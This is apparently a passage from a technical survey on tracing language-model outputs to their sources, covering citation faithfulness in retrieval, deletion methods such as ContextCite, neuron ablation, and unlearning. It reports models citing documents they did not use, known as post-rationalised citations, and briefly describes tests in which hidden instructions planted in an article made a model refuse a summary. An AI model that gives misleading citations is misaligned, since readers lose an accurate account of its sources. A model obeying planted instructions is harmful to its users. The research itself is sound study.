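Another method of scoring documents without retraining might also name different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. It tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two random training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients. When they used different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only if one method was based on shared words and the other on similar meaning.

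The researchers read some of the closest matches to see why the rankings differed. BM25 often grouped documents that contained the same standard instructions. Gradient methods tended to group documents that asked for the same kind of response, including refusals of unsafe requests, even when the topics were unrelated. The study did not test which ranking better predicts the effect of removal. The researchers warn that someone who wants to claim that certain documents influenced a model could choose a method that supports the claim, even if other methods did not.

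## Does a matching passage in the prompt cause the answer?

Researchers can directly measure the effect of a document in the prompt by deleting it and running the same model again. The question of whether a matching passage caused the answer often arises in retrieval-augmented generation, where the answer usually matches one of the retrieved documents and many systems also cite it. The model could still have produced the same answer from its training. Deleting the passage tests this, but if another passage contains the same information, the answer may stay the same even if the model used the deleted one.

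### Citations added afterwards

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that says the same. They call this post-rationalisation. A reader can't detect it by checking the page, because the page supports the answer whether or not the model used it.

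The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for this kind of task. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again. The added phrase stated no facts, so the model had no reason to cite that document for it. The new answer contained the same phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the researchers counted how often the model now cited the altered document for it.

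The model cited the planted document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the researchers had chosen it at random. The figure was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited before, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, which overstates the result. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited, and nobody plants documents in ordinary use. The document that originally supplied the phrase also seems to have stayed in the prompt, so the model may have taken its answer from that document and cited the planted one as well. The experiment shows that Command R+ chooses citations partly by matching words, but it doesn't measure how many answers came from memory. It also covers only one model, which is now more than two years old.

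Training a model to give correct answers may not reduce post-rationalisation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared the rate of post-rationalisation in two search agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, with that of an untrained baseline on four datasets. Both agents had been trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded them when their final answer agreed with a reference answer. Their rates ranged from 1.6 percentage points lower than the baseline's to 4.3 points higher, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Some intervals were more than ten points wide, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. But there is little reason to expect an improvement, because the reward does not depend on whether the cited passage produced the sentence that cites it.

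### Deleting one passage at a time

The basic measure is how much less probable the answer becomes, per token, when one passage is missing:

fall(d) = (1 / L) × [log P(y | q, C) − log P(y | q, C without d)]

Here y is the answer the model gave, L is its length in tokens, q is the question, C is the set of passages and d is the deleted passage. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Peiyang Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure. Because the answer already exists, the model can score all its tokens in one run instead of producing them one by one. Five passages take six runs, one with the full prompt and one for each deletion.

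Suppose someone asks when the ferry leaves, and the search returns the company's timetable, a hotel page that repeats it, and a page about the island's lighthouse. The model answers "The Tarn Holm ferry leaves at nine daily", which is eight tokens if every word counts as one. With invented probabilities and logarithms in bits, the results might be:

| Deleted | Probability of the answer | Fall per token |
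|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | – |
| Company's timetable | 0.48 | 0.007 |
| Hotel page | 0.48 | 0.007 |
| Lighthouse page | 0.50 | 0 |
| Timetable and hotel page | 0.002 | 1.0 |

The timetable and the hotel page both give the departure time, so when pages are deleted one at a time, each seems to matter hardly more than the lighthouse page. Deleting both makes the answer 250 times less probable. This is overdetermination, as with copies in training data, but it is easy to detect here because there are only eight combinations of three passages to test, and no test requires training a model. Shapley values assign half a bit per token of the effect to the timetable and the same to the hotel page.

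*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is feasible only for small numbers of documents. Its method also makes the simplifying assumption that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

If the answer had remained probable after both deletions, that would have meant the model had either learned the departure time in training or guessed it. Deleting passages from the prompt can't show which of the two happened.

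Averaging over tokens can also hide an effect. In the example, nearly all of the eight lost bits belong to the word "nine". If the sentence were part of a 400-token answer about the island, the same loss would average only 0.02 bits per token. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem with averages over training documents. Scoring one statement at a time avoids the problem.

### Keeping the old answer or writing a new one

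Researchers can also delete a passage, let the model write a new answer, and compare it with the old one. This may give a different result from scoring the old answer. Suppose only the timetable contains the word "daily". Without the timetable, the model might write "every day", so the old answer becomes much less probable although the information hasn't changed. Conversely, the probability of "nine" might fall from 0.9 to 0.6, but greedy decoding would still produce it.

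After deleting a passage from the prompt, researchers can either generate a new answer or measure how probable the original answer remains. A new answer is closer to what a user would see, but the original answer's probability is easier to measure and shows small effects that a new answer would hide. However, the model scores each token of the original answer after reading the ones before it, so earlier tokens can reveal the information that was deleted. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the passage with the birth year makes the first sentence less probable, but may hardly affect the second, which the model can work out from the first.

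Differences in answer length cause a further problem. Peiyang Liu and colleagues found that models given more passages wrote longer and more cautious answers, which made the fall per token smaller. They used passages about unrelated topics to set a threshold for counting a passage as used, then applied it to passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Up to 37% of these passages counted as used when the model scored answers it had written freely, but the rate stayed close to the intended one when it scored the same fixed text throughout. The 37% are not all errors, because a passage can affect the wording of an answer without containing the answer.

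### ContextCite

Deleting one sentence at a time from a long prompt takes many runs and misses repeated information. ContextCite instead deletes random groups of sentences and fits a simple formula to the results. It works as follows:

1. Make a number of copies of the prompt, usually 32, and delete each sentence from each copy with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate the probability p that the model gives to the original answer, or to one statement in it, after each of these prompts.
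3. Find the weights w that best fit log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is missing.

The weight of a sentence is its score. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which Yu and colleagues also used for training documents. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, so 32 prompts can be enough for a text of 98 sentences, as in one of the researchers' examples. In theory, the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

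Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well ContextCite's scores predict the effect of removing text. They deleted new random groups of sentences, added up the scores of the sentences that remained, and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the answer's actual probabilities. They used question answering and news summaries, with Llama-3-8B and a smaller model, Phi-3-mini. They report high correlations for sentences and lower ones for individual words, which depend more on each other. With 32 prompts, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and single deletions.

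The ContextCite paper also tested its method on prompts with a known cause, where an article contained a hidden instruction that made the model misbehave. ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time, although some test sets had only about 20 examples.

A high rank correlation does not guarantee accurate predictions, as the ferry example shows. Fitting the formula to all the combinations of passages, without the small shrinkage that LASSO adds, gives a weight of 3.1 to the timetable, 3.1 to the hotel page and 0 to the lighthouse page. The formula then predicts:

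| Pages with the departure time | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| One | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.009 |

The weights show that both pages matter, which single deletions do not show. But the formula predicts a large fall when one page is missing, and the actual fall is tiny. The rank correlation would not detect this error, because the predictions are in the right order.

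Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail when many sentences contain the same information, and suggest checking it on deletions not used for fitting. The weights also shrink as copies are added. With five copies of the departure time, each would have a weight of about 0.4, and on average only one in 32 random prompts would lack all five.

Running the model 32 more times for every answer may take too much compute. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a faster method called AT2, which uses the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. AT2 learns from deletion experiments which of these weights predict the effect of a deletion. Once trained, it takes less than half as long as one run of the model. Like an influence function, it estimates the effect of a deletion without carrying it out.

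### Removal compared with word search

Peiyang Liu and colleagues compared deletion with BM25 as ways to rank retrieved passages. They built prompts of 3 to 24 passages, exactly two of which contained answers to the question. They then measured how often each method ranked a passage with an answer above one without, which random guessing would do half the time.

When the other passages were about unrelated topics, BM25 and a search for similar meaning were right almost every time in prompts of 24 passages, and deletion was right 83% of the time. When the other passages were about the same topic but did not contain an answer, BM25 was right 44% of the time in prompts of three passages, the search for similar meaning 48%, and deletion 88%. Deletion was still right 82% of the time in prompts of 24. BM25 had apparently been recognising the topic, which is a serious weakness in practice because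 passages retrieved for a question are nearly always on its topic.

This test, like many tests of influence functions, checks whether a passage contains an answer, not whether the model used it. The 82% and 88% may therefore understate how well deletion identifies causes.

Deletion also did better than expected when several passages contained the same answer. The passages it ranked highest contained 79% of the answers between them, 14.4 percentage points more than with a random order. ContextCite was 10.5 points better than random, and BM25 was no better than random. This is consistent with the ferry example, where both pages scored close to zero, because small differences are enough to rank passages. A page that scores 0.007 still ranks above one that scores 0, and finding either copy is enough in this test. Someone who treated every passage below a fixed threshold as unused would miss both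 copies.

Such a threshold would also have to depend on the size of the prompt. In Peiyang Liu and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of passages reduced the share that counted as used by a little over a third. The share also fell when passages had little information in common, so redundancy can't be the only reason.

Repeated information can affect which questions end up in a benchmark. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark for long documents. The benchmark's developers had masked each part of a page, treated the part with the largest effect on the answer as the source, and discarded ambiguous cases. Among 145 questions the study checked, the benchmark had kept 68% of those whose answer appeared only once in the document and 37% of those whose answer appeared again elsewhere. The second group had only 30 questions, so the figures are rough. But if this selection is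 common, tests of deletion methods contain too few of the cases where deletion is most likely to fail.

### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Deleting a passage can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Deletion also shifts the position of the text that follows. Peiyang Liu and colleagues tested whether this shift mattered by replacing passages with neutral text of the same length, and got nearly the same results as with deletion.

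Replacing a fact in a passage with a false one tests whether the passage can control the answer, even if the model could answer without it. Suppose the company's timetable is the only relevant passage, and the model has also memorised the departure time. Deleting the timetable changes nothing, which shows only that the model didn't need it. If researchers instead change "nine" to "seven" in the timetable and the model answers "seven", it was following the passage.

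| After deletion | After changing "nine" to "seven" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | "Seven" | The model took the time from the passage and had no other source |
| "Nine" | "Seven" | The model follows the passage but could have answered without it |
| "Nine" | "Nine" | Memory, a guess or another copy in the prompt |
| Answer changes | "Nine" | The passage helped in another way, such as by reminding the model of a memorised timetable |

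The third row is the weakest evidence. A model that would normally copy from the timetable might reject "seven" because it conflicts with what it learned in training, so the false fact may change which source the model uses. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in a test of citation faithfulness that they propose but did not run. If someone alters the relevant information, a model that cited it faithfully should either change its statement or reach the same statement in another way, for instance from memory. So an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

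When the prompt contains two copies, researchers have to change both. If they change only the company's timetable, the two copies conflict, and the answer may depend on which page comes first or looks more official. A made-up but plausible value works better than an absurd one, which is less likely to affect the answer.

### Annotated sources as a standard

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) studies longer conversations, in which an assistant looks up information and repeats it several messages later. In one, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. This depends on the customer's health problem and an insurance entry in the booking, both mentioned much earlier. Instead of these, a method that examined the conversation once picked the message confirming the cancellation, which did not mention insurance.

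Tokengeist finds the messages that a statement depends on, then repeats the search on those messages until it reaches something from outside the assistant. It can use any scoring method at each step. The researchers tested it on two sets of conversations, ConFETTI and TauBench, for which they had annotated the sources of 3,970 statements. The table shows the percentage of annotated original sources that each method found, and a score out of 100 for how well it identified the links between messages. The figures are averages over four models.

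| Method | Sources, ConFETTI | Sources, TauBench | Links, ConFETTI | Links, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning, one search | 58.5 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| ContextCite, one search | 39.1 | 24.0 | 38.1 | 17.1 |
| Similar meaning, repeated | 80.7 | 76.5 | 37.4 | 14.7 |
| ContextCite, repeated | 83.9 | 78.2 | 65.8 | 48.6 |

With a single search, ContextCite found fewer of the original sources than a search that uses no information about the model. Tang and colleagues think this may be because ContextCite gives most sentences a weight of zero. They used 64 random deletions, which is too few to fit every weight separately for the median ConFETTI conversation of 77 sentences.

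Repetition within the conversation is probably another reason. Suppose the customer gives a booking number in message 3 and the assistant repeats it in message 10. If researchers remove message 3 from the finished conversation, the final answer hardly changes because message 10 still contains the number, so ContextCite's low score for message 3 is correct. If they removed message 3 and reran the conversation from that point, the assistant would never receive the number, and the answer would probably change. The annotators looked for where the information came from, which is closer to the second experiment. Repeating the search narrows the gap because it also scores what message 10 depended on, and ContextCite then finds sources slightly better than similarity of meaning does.

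Language models from OpenAI produced the annotations by reading the conversations, and people checked a sample and settled the worst disagreements. The annotations therefore don't record what caused the answers either. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with these annotations, not with the model's internal causes. In TauBench, GPT-4.1 had written the assistant's messages, but the deletions measured smaller open models' reliance on the text, so even a perfect causal method would have described those models and not GPT-4.1.

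Annotated sources are still informative for some statements. The benchmark favours details such as ID numbers, dates and amounts. A model can't guess a booking number or have learned it in training, so the number must have come from the conversation, and annotators will usually mark correctly where it first appeared. But for a well-known fact like the capital of Germany, an annotator would mark the page containing "Berlin" whether or not the model used it.

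Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that contributed to it. A person checking an answer needs sources that support it, and annotations are a good standard for finding them. A causal method should be judged by whether it predicts how the answer changes when passages are removed. *MaxShapley* (2025) reports separate comparisons with sources chosen by people and with Shapley values calculated from many removals.

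One of ContextCite's failures in the hidden-instruction tests shows why this matters. The researchers inserted text into an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. This was a mistake by the test's standard, but the model still refused when the researchers removed the inserted text.

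## Can switching off parts of the network show that a passage was recalled?

If a model has memorised the ferry sentence and also has it in its prompt, deleting it from the prompt doesn't change the output. To find out which source the model used, researchers have to switch off selected parts of the network and check whether the model still writes the passage. They can find neurons that matter much more to one memorised passage than to other text. But switching these off usually makes the model worse at producing other text too, and it doesn't show which document the model learned the passage from.

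### Switching off a neuron

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

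Here h is a neuron's activation, which depends on the text, and v is a list of weights fixed during training. Setting h₁ to zero removes the first neuron's contribution. This is called component ablation, and it works similarly for attention heads and single weights.

Zero can be an unusual value for a neuron, so setting a neuron to zero may disrupt later layers. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3 on ordinary text and is 5 on the ferry sentence. Setting it to zero removes all 5, including the 3 that later layers receive on average. Mean ablation sets it to 3 instead, which removes only the 2 that this sentence adds to the average.

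Almost any damage to a network makes its text less predictable, so researchers also measure the effect on control text:

specific effect = fall in log P(passage) − fall in log P(control text)

If an ablation lowers the log-probability of the ferry sentence by 30 bits and that of a control sentence by 4 bits, the effect specific to the ferry sentence is 26 bits. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons provides a further check.

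Everything a model writes, including the alphabet and sentences it has never seen, depends on some of its neurons. Researchers who search for the neurons that matter most to a passage will therefore find some, whether or not the model memorised it. A good control text would be an unseen passage that the model predicts equally well, and researchers would search separately for the neurons that matter most to it.

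Even with ideal controls, the test is run on the network after training. If two hundred copies of the ferry sentence all changed the same weights, switching those weights off removes the copies' combined effect and doesn't show how much any one page contributed.

### Searching for the neurons behind a passage

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five ways of finding the neurons responsible for a memorised passage. They first tested the methods on cases where they knew which neurons were responsible. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older data. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of neurons and trained only the weights attached to them until the model had memorised the sentence. They then checked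 whether each method could identify those neurons.

The best method, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons can be switched off while the model still reproduces the passage, and selects the ones that must stay on. When researchers altered 0.1% of the neurons and had the method select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the altered neurons in three of the four models. At least four in five of the neurons it selected had not been altered, because it selected five times as many as the researchers had changed.

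The researchers then tested passages that models had memorised in ordinary training, where nobody knows which neurons store them. They switched off the neurons that each method identified and measured what share of a passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly, given the correct preceding text. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons. Integrated gradients estimates a neuron's contribution from gradients as its activation rises from zero to its actual value.

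| Model | Method | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Random | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
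| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Random | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Ablating random neurons had almost no effect, so the methods had found neurons that matter for recalling the target passage. But in the larger model, ablating the neurons Hard Concrete chose also reduced recall of the other memorised passages, by a quarter as much as it reduced recall of the target. Ablating the neurons integrated gradients chose did less damage to the other passages but also erased less of the target.

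The damage often extended to related text. Switching off the neurons for one postal address made GPT2-XL worse at recalling other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. They found web pages that quote several poems and books together, so the model may have learned some of these passages from the same documents.

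Testing neurons one at a time has the same weakness as removing documents one at a time. One of the five methods switched off each neuron separately and ranked it by the effect. Switching off the neurons it chose erased less of the target passage than switching off those chosen by Hard Concrete. The researchers take this as a sign that the effects of single neurons don't reliably predict the effect of switching off many together. Memorised passages were also spread over many layers. Switching off a few neurons in each of 47 layers erased more of the target than switching off the same number in any one layer except the first, where switching off neurons damaged every passage.

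These tests ablated only feed-forward neurons, and only by setting them to zero. A passage could also depend on attention heads. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), which studied a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, highlighted one such head.

### Recall that depends on ordinary language ability

If the neurons used to recall a memorised passage also support the model's general abilities, losing the passage after ablating them doesn't prove that they stored it. Huang and colleagues tested how much general ability contributes to recall by training two 160-million-parameter models from the same Pythia checkpoint on almost the same data. One model's data included extra passages, which it memorised, while the control model never saw them.

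The researchers examined 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised passages. The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of them, so predicting those tokens did not require memory of the passage. For the others, the researchers copied internal states from the model that had memorised the passages into the control model while both read the same opening. When they copied the last layer's states, the control model produced the memorised token 85% of the time, which shows that the two models' states are largely interchangeable.

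They then asked how much of the work in each layer required weights trained on the passage. They compared copying a feed-forward network's output into the control model with copying only its input, so that the control model's own weights had to do the computation. The result is a share:

share = (success with input copied − baseline) / (success with output copied − baseline)

The baseline is the success rate when the researchers copy neither the input nor the output. If the success rate is 10% at baseline, 40% with the input copied and 60% with the output copied, the share is 30/50, or 0.6. This means that weights never trained on the passage can produce 60% of the improvement that comes from copying the layer's output.

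The actual share was above 50% in most layers, for both attention and feed-forward networks. In a few lower layers it was about 30%, and these layers probably store more of the memorised information. But no intervention on a single layer made the control model continue a passage for long. It often produced one or two of the memorised tokens and almost never four.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that this overlap depends on the kind of text. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. For a second model, they added strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They used integrated gradients to locate the responsible neurons, then switched them off. The random strings were easy to remove with little harm to the model, but the ordinary stories were much harder to remove. Researchers often use random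 strings to study memorisation because no model could guess them, but such tests will make ablation look more precise than it is for timetables, licences and novels.

Researchers can also look for signs of recall without switching anything off. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained classifiers on the attention weights of three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. It concludes that the models use general language ability to guess a significant proportion of the passages they can complete. This evidence is less direct than evidence from ablation, because a pattern in the attention weights may accompany recall without producing it. The study also left out the feed-forward networks.

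### Copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights

A model can repeat a sentence from its prompt even if the sentence wasn't in its training data. Attention heads called induction heads, or copying heads, do much of this copying. If the prompt contains "Tarn Holm" and the model has just written "Tarn" again, a copying head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Tarn" and makes "Holm" more probable. The head doesn't need to have stored anything about Tarn Holm. Recall, by contrast, requires information from weights that training on the sentence has changed.

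Suppose the ferry sentence is in the prompt and the model has also memorised it. Researchers have found a set of copying heads and a set of neurons that seem to support recall. They can test both sets on two simpler cases first, an invented sentence in the prompt, which the model can only copy, and a memorised sentence that isn't in the prompt, which it can only recall. With invented figures, the probability of the correct next word might be:

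| Sentence | Nothing off | Copying heads off | Recall neurons off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, in the prompt | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Memorised, not in the prompt | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Memorised and in the prompt | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The first two rows show that each ablation blocks one route and leaves the other open. The third row is another case of overdetermination, this time inside the network. Either route is enough to produce the output, so neither ablation has much effect alone.

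Replacing the information that passes along one route can reveal more than blocking the route. The researchers run the model on a second prompt in which the timetable gives the departure time as "seven". They save the output of the copying heads and insert it into a run on the original prompt. If the model now writes "seven", the copying heads were controlling the word, even though the model could have recalled "nine". If it still writes "nine", recall or some other route was stronger. Editing the prompt would be a less specific test, because the edit affects every part of the network that uses the timetable.

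Real networks are unlikely to separate copying from recall so neatly. A model needs attention to connect the opening of a memorised passage with its continuation, so switching off copying heads could weaken recall as well. Copying heads also help the model predict text that repeats itself, whether or not it has seen that text before. They have other functions too. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models without their induction heads get worse at learning from examples in the prompt. The two simpler cases are therefore necessary controls.

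### Which training data produces a copying head

Chen, Luo and Pan also traced copying heads to the training data that helped to form them. They adapted the influence function to estimate how a training example z affects a score for one part of the network, instead of the loss on an output:

influence(z) = −g(z)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(score)

The head's score measures how well the head performs its function, such as finding the earlier occurrence of a repeated token. The calculation replaces the output's gradient in the usual formula with the gradient of this score, g(score), and includes only the chosen head's parameters. A positive result means that giving the example more weight in training would strengthen the head.

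The researchers checked these estimates by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when copying heads normally appear. When they left out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data from that period, the heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating the same examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had hardly any effect.

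The heads eventually reached similar scores with and without the influential examples, so these examples affected when a head formed but not whether it did. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in calling them necessary for the heads to develop. In another test, the heads kept developing while the training software ignored a random 95% of the examples. The researchers themselves conclude that the heads are a product of the training data as a whole.

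Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX documents, program code and meaningless repeated strings such as "Aczg". The researchers had a language model write programs to generate artificial text with similar patterns. Adding this text raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% in the four models. They also calculated influence scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those because it would have taken too much computation.

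If a model copies the ferry sentence from its prompt, some of the training data that helped it learn to copy may therefore be XML files that never mention a ferry. No span search would connect those files with the sentence. The wording came from the prompt, so "the training data caused this output" would be true here, but in a sense few people intend.

### Unlearning as a substitute for retraining

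Machine unlearning alters a finished model, so it takes far less computation than retraining without the text. This makes it appealing as a test, in which researchers unlearn a document and see which outputs disappear.

Huang and colleagues examined three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters. The model had memorised the 50 tokens that followed each 50-token prompt, and the methods were meant to make it forget them. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step to make the memorised passage less probable. Sparse fine-tuning does something similar but changes only a few weights, and neuron pruning switches off selected neurons.

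The researchers then tried about a thousand variations of each prompt. Some were shorter or longer than the original, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens that the model still reproduced with the most successful variation of each kind.

| Method | Original prompt | Shorter or longer prompt | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
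| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. The methods evidently weakened the link between one prompt and its continuation but left much of the memorised text in the weights. Neuron pruning held up better, but it often made the model repeat itself meaninglessly.

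The test tends to slightly overstate what the model remembers, because the longer prompts contained up to 20 tokens of the text it was supposed to have forgotten, and taking the best of a thousand attempts makes a lucky match more likely. Running the same prompts on a model trained without the passages would show how much can be guessed. But the similar-word prompts contained none of the continuation, and they still recovered about ten more tokens on average.

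Newer methods may do better. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* compared many methods on small models and found that most earlier ones were either fast or effective, but not both. Its own method, Balanced Subnet, performed best on several measures. Even with better suppression, unlearning a passage would not be equivalent to removing its source from the training data.

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call unlearning an imperfect proxy. They cite studies in which a model recovered suppressed facts after further training on independent facts. That training could not have taught the model the suppressed facts, so they must still have been in the weights. They also cite evidence that unlearning can leave gaps in a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. They would use unlearning only to choose which data to test, and then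 retrain to measure the effect.

Unlearning can also remove too much. A model retrained without the ferry company's page may still write the ferry sentence, because it learned the sentence from a hotel's copy or can guess most of it. If researchers unlearn the page by making its sentences less probable, they suppress the ferry sentence regardless of where the model learned it. The unlearned model would then stop writing a sentence that the retrained model still writes, wrongly suggesting that the company's page was necessary.

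### Confining memorised text to chosen neurons

Developers could decide before training where a network should store memorised text, instead of searching for it afterwards. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan first tried the obvious design of dividing the feed-forward neurons into two groups. They let repeated stories change only the weights of one group, and all other text change only the weights of the other. After training, they switched off the group that had learned the repeated stories.

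This worked badly. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before the ablation, because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the neurons that had learned from them made it worse still, and the harm grew with longer training. The two groups had trained together, so each had adapted to the other's output. For a simplified network, the researchers prove that such an ablation does not recover the model that training without the passage would have produced. Switching off the weights that a passage changed is therefore not equivalent to never training on it, even if researchers know exactly which weights those are.

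Their second design lets every passage change a shared set of neurons, 70% of the total in the small experiments. The remaining neurons form a pool. Each passage has an identifier that activates the same 30% of the pool whenever the passage comes up in training, and different passages activate different combinations. Whatever is useful for many texts builds up in the shared neurons, and the exact wording of a passage builds up in the pool neurons that passage activates, where other text rarely overwrites it. The researchers call the pool neurons memorisation sinks and switch them all off after training.

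The tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated children's stories. An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories far better than unseen ones. In a model with memorisation sinks, switching off the pool closed at least half of that gap, and the model still predicted unseen stories about as well as the ordinary model did.

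In such a model, a passage that becomes much less probable when the pool is switched off was probably stored there, and switching it off does little harm to other text. If a passage stays probable, the result is harder to interpret, because up to half of the gap remained. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether more determined prompting could extract the passages.

The method depends on giving every repetition of a passage the same identifier. It still worked with errors in 10% of cases, but not in 50%. If the training software gave the ferry company's timetable and a hotel's slightly altered version different identifiers, their common wording could be stored in the shared neurons, which the ablation does not switch off.

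### Models with removable sources

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) describes a way to remove a source exactly from an image generator. It uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and produce an image by repeatedly predicting and removing some of the noise. Dai and Gifford trained several models separately, each on part of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove a training image, they switched off every model trained on it and generated the picture again from the same noise.

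The difficulty is removing one source without also removing others. With four models, each source can be assigned to a different pair, which allows for six sources. If source A is in models 1 and 2, switching those off removes A completely, while every other source is still in model 3, model 4 or both. The number of sources a design can handle grows very quickly with the number of models. With 22 models and each source in half of them, there are about 705,000 combinations.

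None of the remaining weights was trained on the removed source, so the problem of overlapping neurons doesn't arise. But the ablation also reduces the number of models in the average. An earlier paper, Dai and Gifford's *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), shows how much this can matter. They trained seven models on seven kinds of handwritten digits, with each kind used in three of the models. They generated 3,000 images and then regenerated each one with one kind of digit removed.

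When Dai and Gifford removed the kind of digit that the image showed, the new image showed a different digit 93% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the removed training images were responsible, because the digit also changed 43% of the time when they removed a different kind. Removing all the training images of a 3, for example, should have little effect on a picture of an 8. Part of the 43% may be real influence between digits, and part may come from averaging four models instead of seven. Dai and Gifford could not separate these effects. A useful control would be to switch off three models chosen so that the remaining four had still been trained on every kind of digit between them. The experiment used none of the 28 sets of three that meet this condition.

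The 2024 study compared ablation with retraining. The researchers trained one ordinary diffusion model on all 384 training images and 384 more models that each left out a different image. For each generated picture, they then checked whether the eight training images whose removal mattered most included any of the eight that looked most like it. This happened for 283 of 1,024 pictures with retraining and 272 with ablation, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods therefore behave alike on average. The comparison does not show that they pick out the same training images, and they might not, since they apply to different models.

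It also shows that resemblance was a poor guide to influence, even with so few images. Resemblance was an even worse guide in larger training sets. For models trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, Dai and Gifford show generated digits that closely resemble a training image but do not visibly change when that image is removed. Finding such a lookalike is the visual equivalent of finding a matching span. People would conclude from it that the training image influenced the output, but here ablation contradicts that conclusion.

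Removing a single source had less effect as the training set grew. Dai and Gifford measured this with the counterfactual radius, the largest distance between a generated image and any of the versions with one source removed. They extrapolate that with 100 million training images, removing any one would make almost no visible difference. Their largest training set had only about 163,000 images, but the trend was clear across 23 sets of models.

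For some images the radius was exactly zero. The researchers trained 20 models on about 60,000 digits made only of black and white pixels, divided into 190 sources of about 316 each. Of 3,731 generated images, 14 stayed the same in every pixel whichever source the researchers removed. They call such images unattributable.

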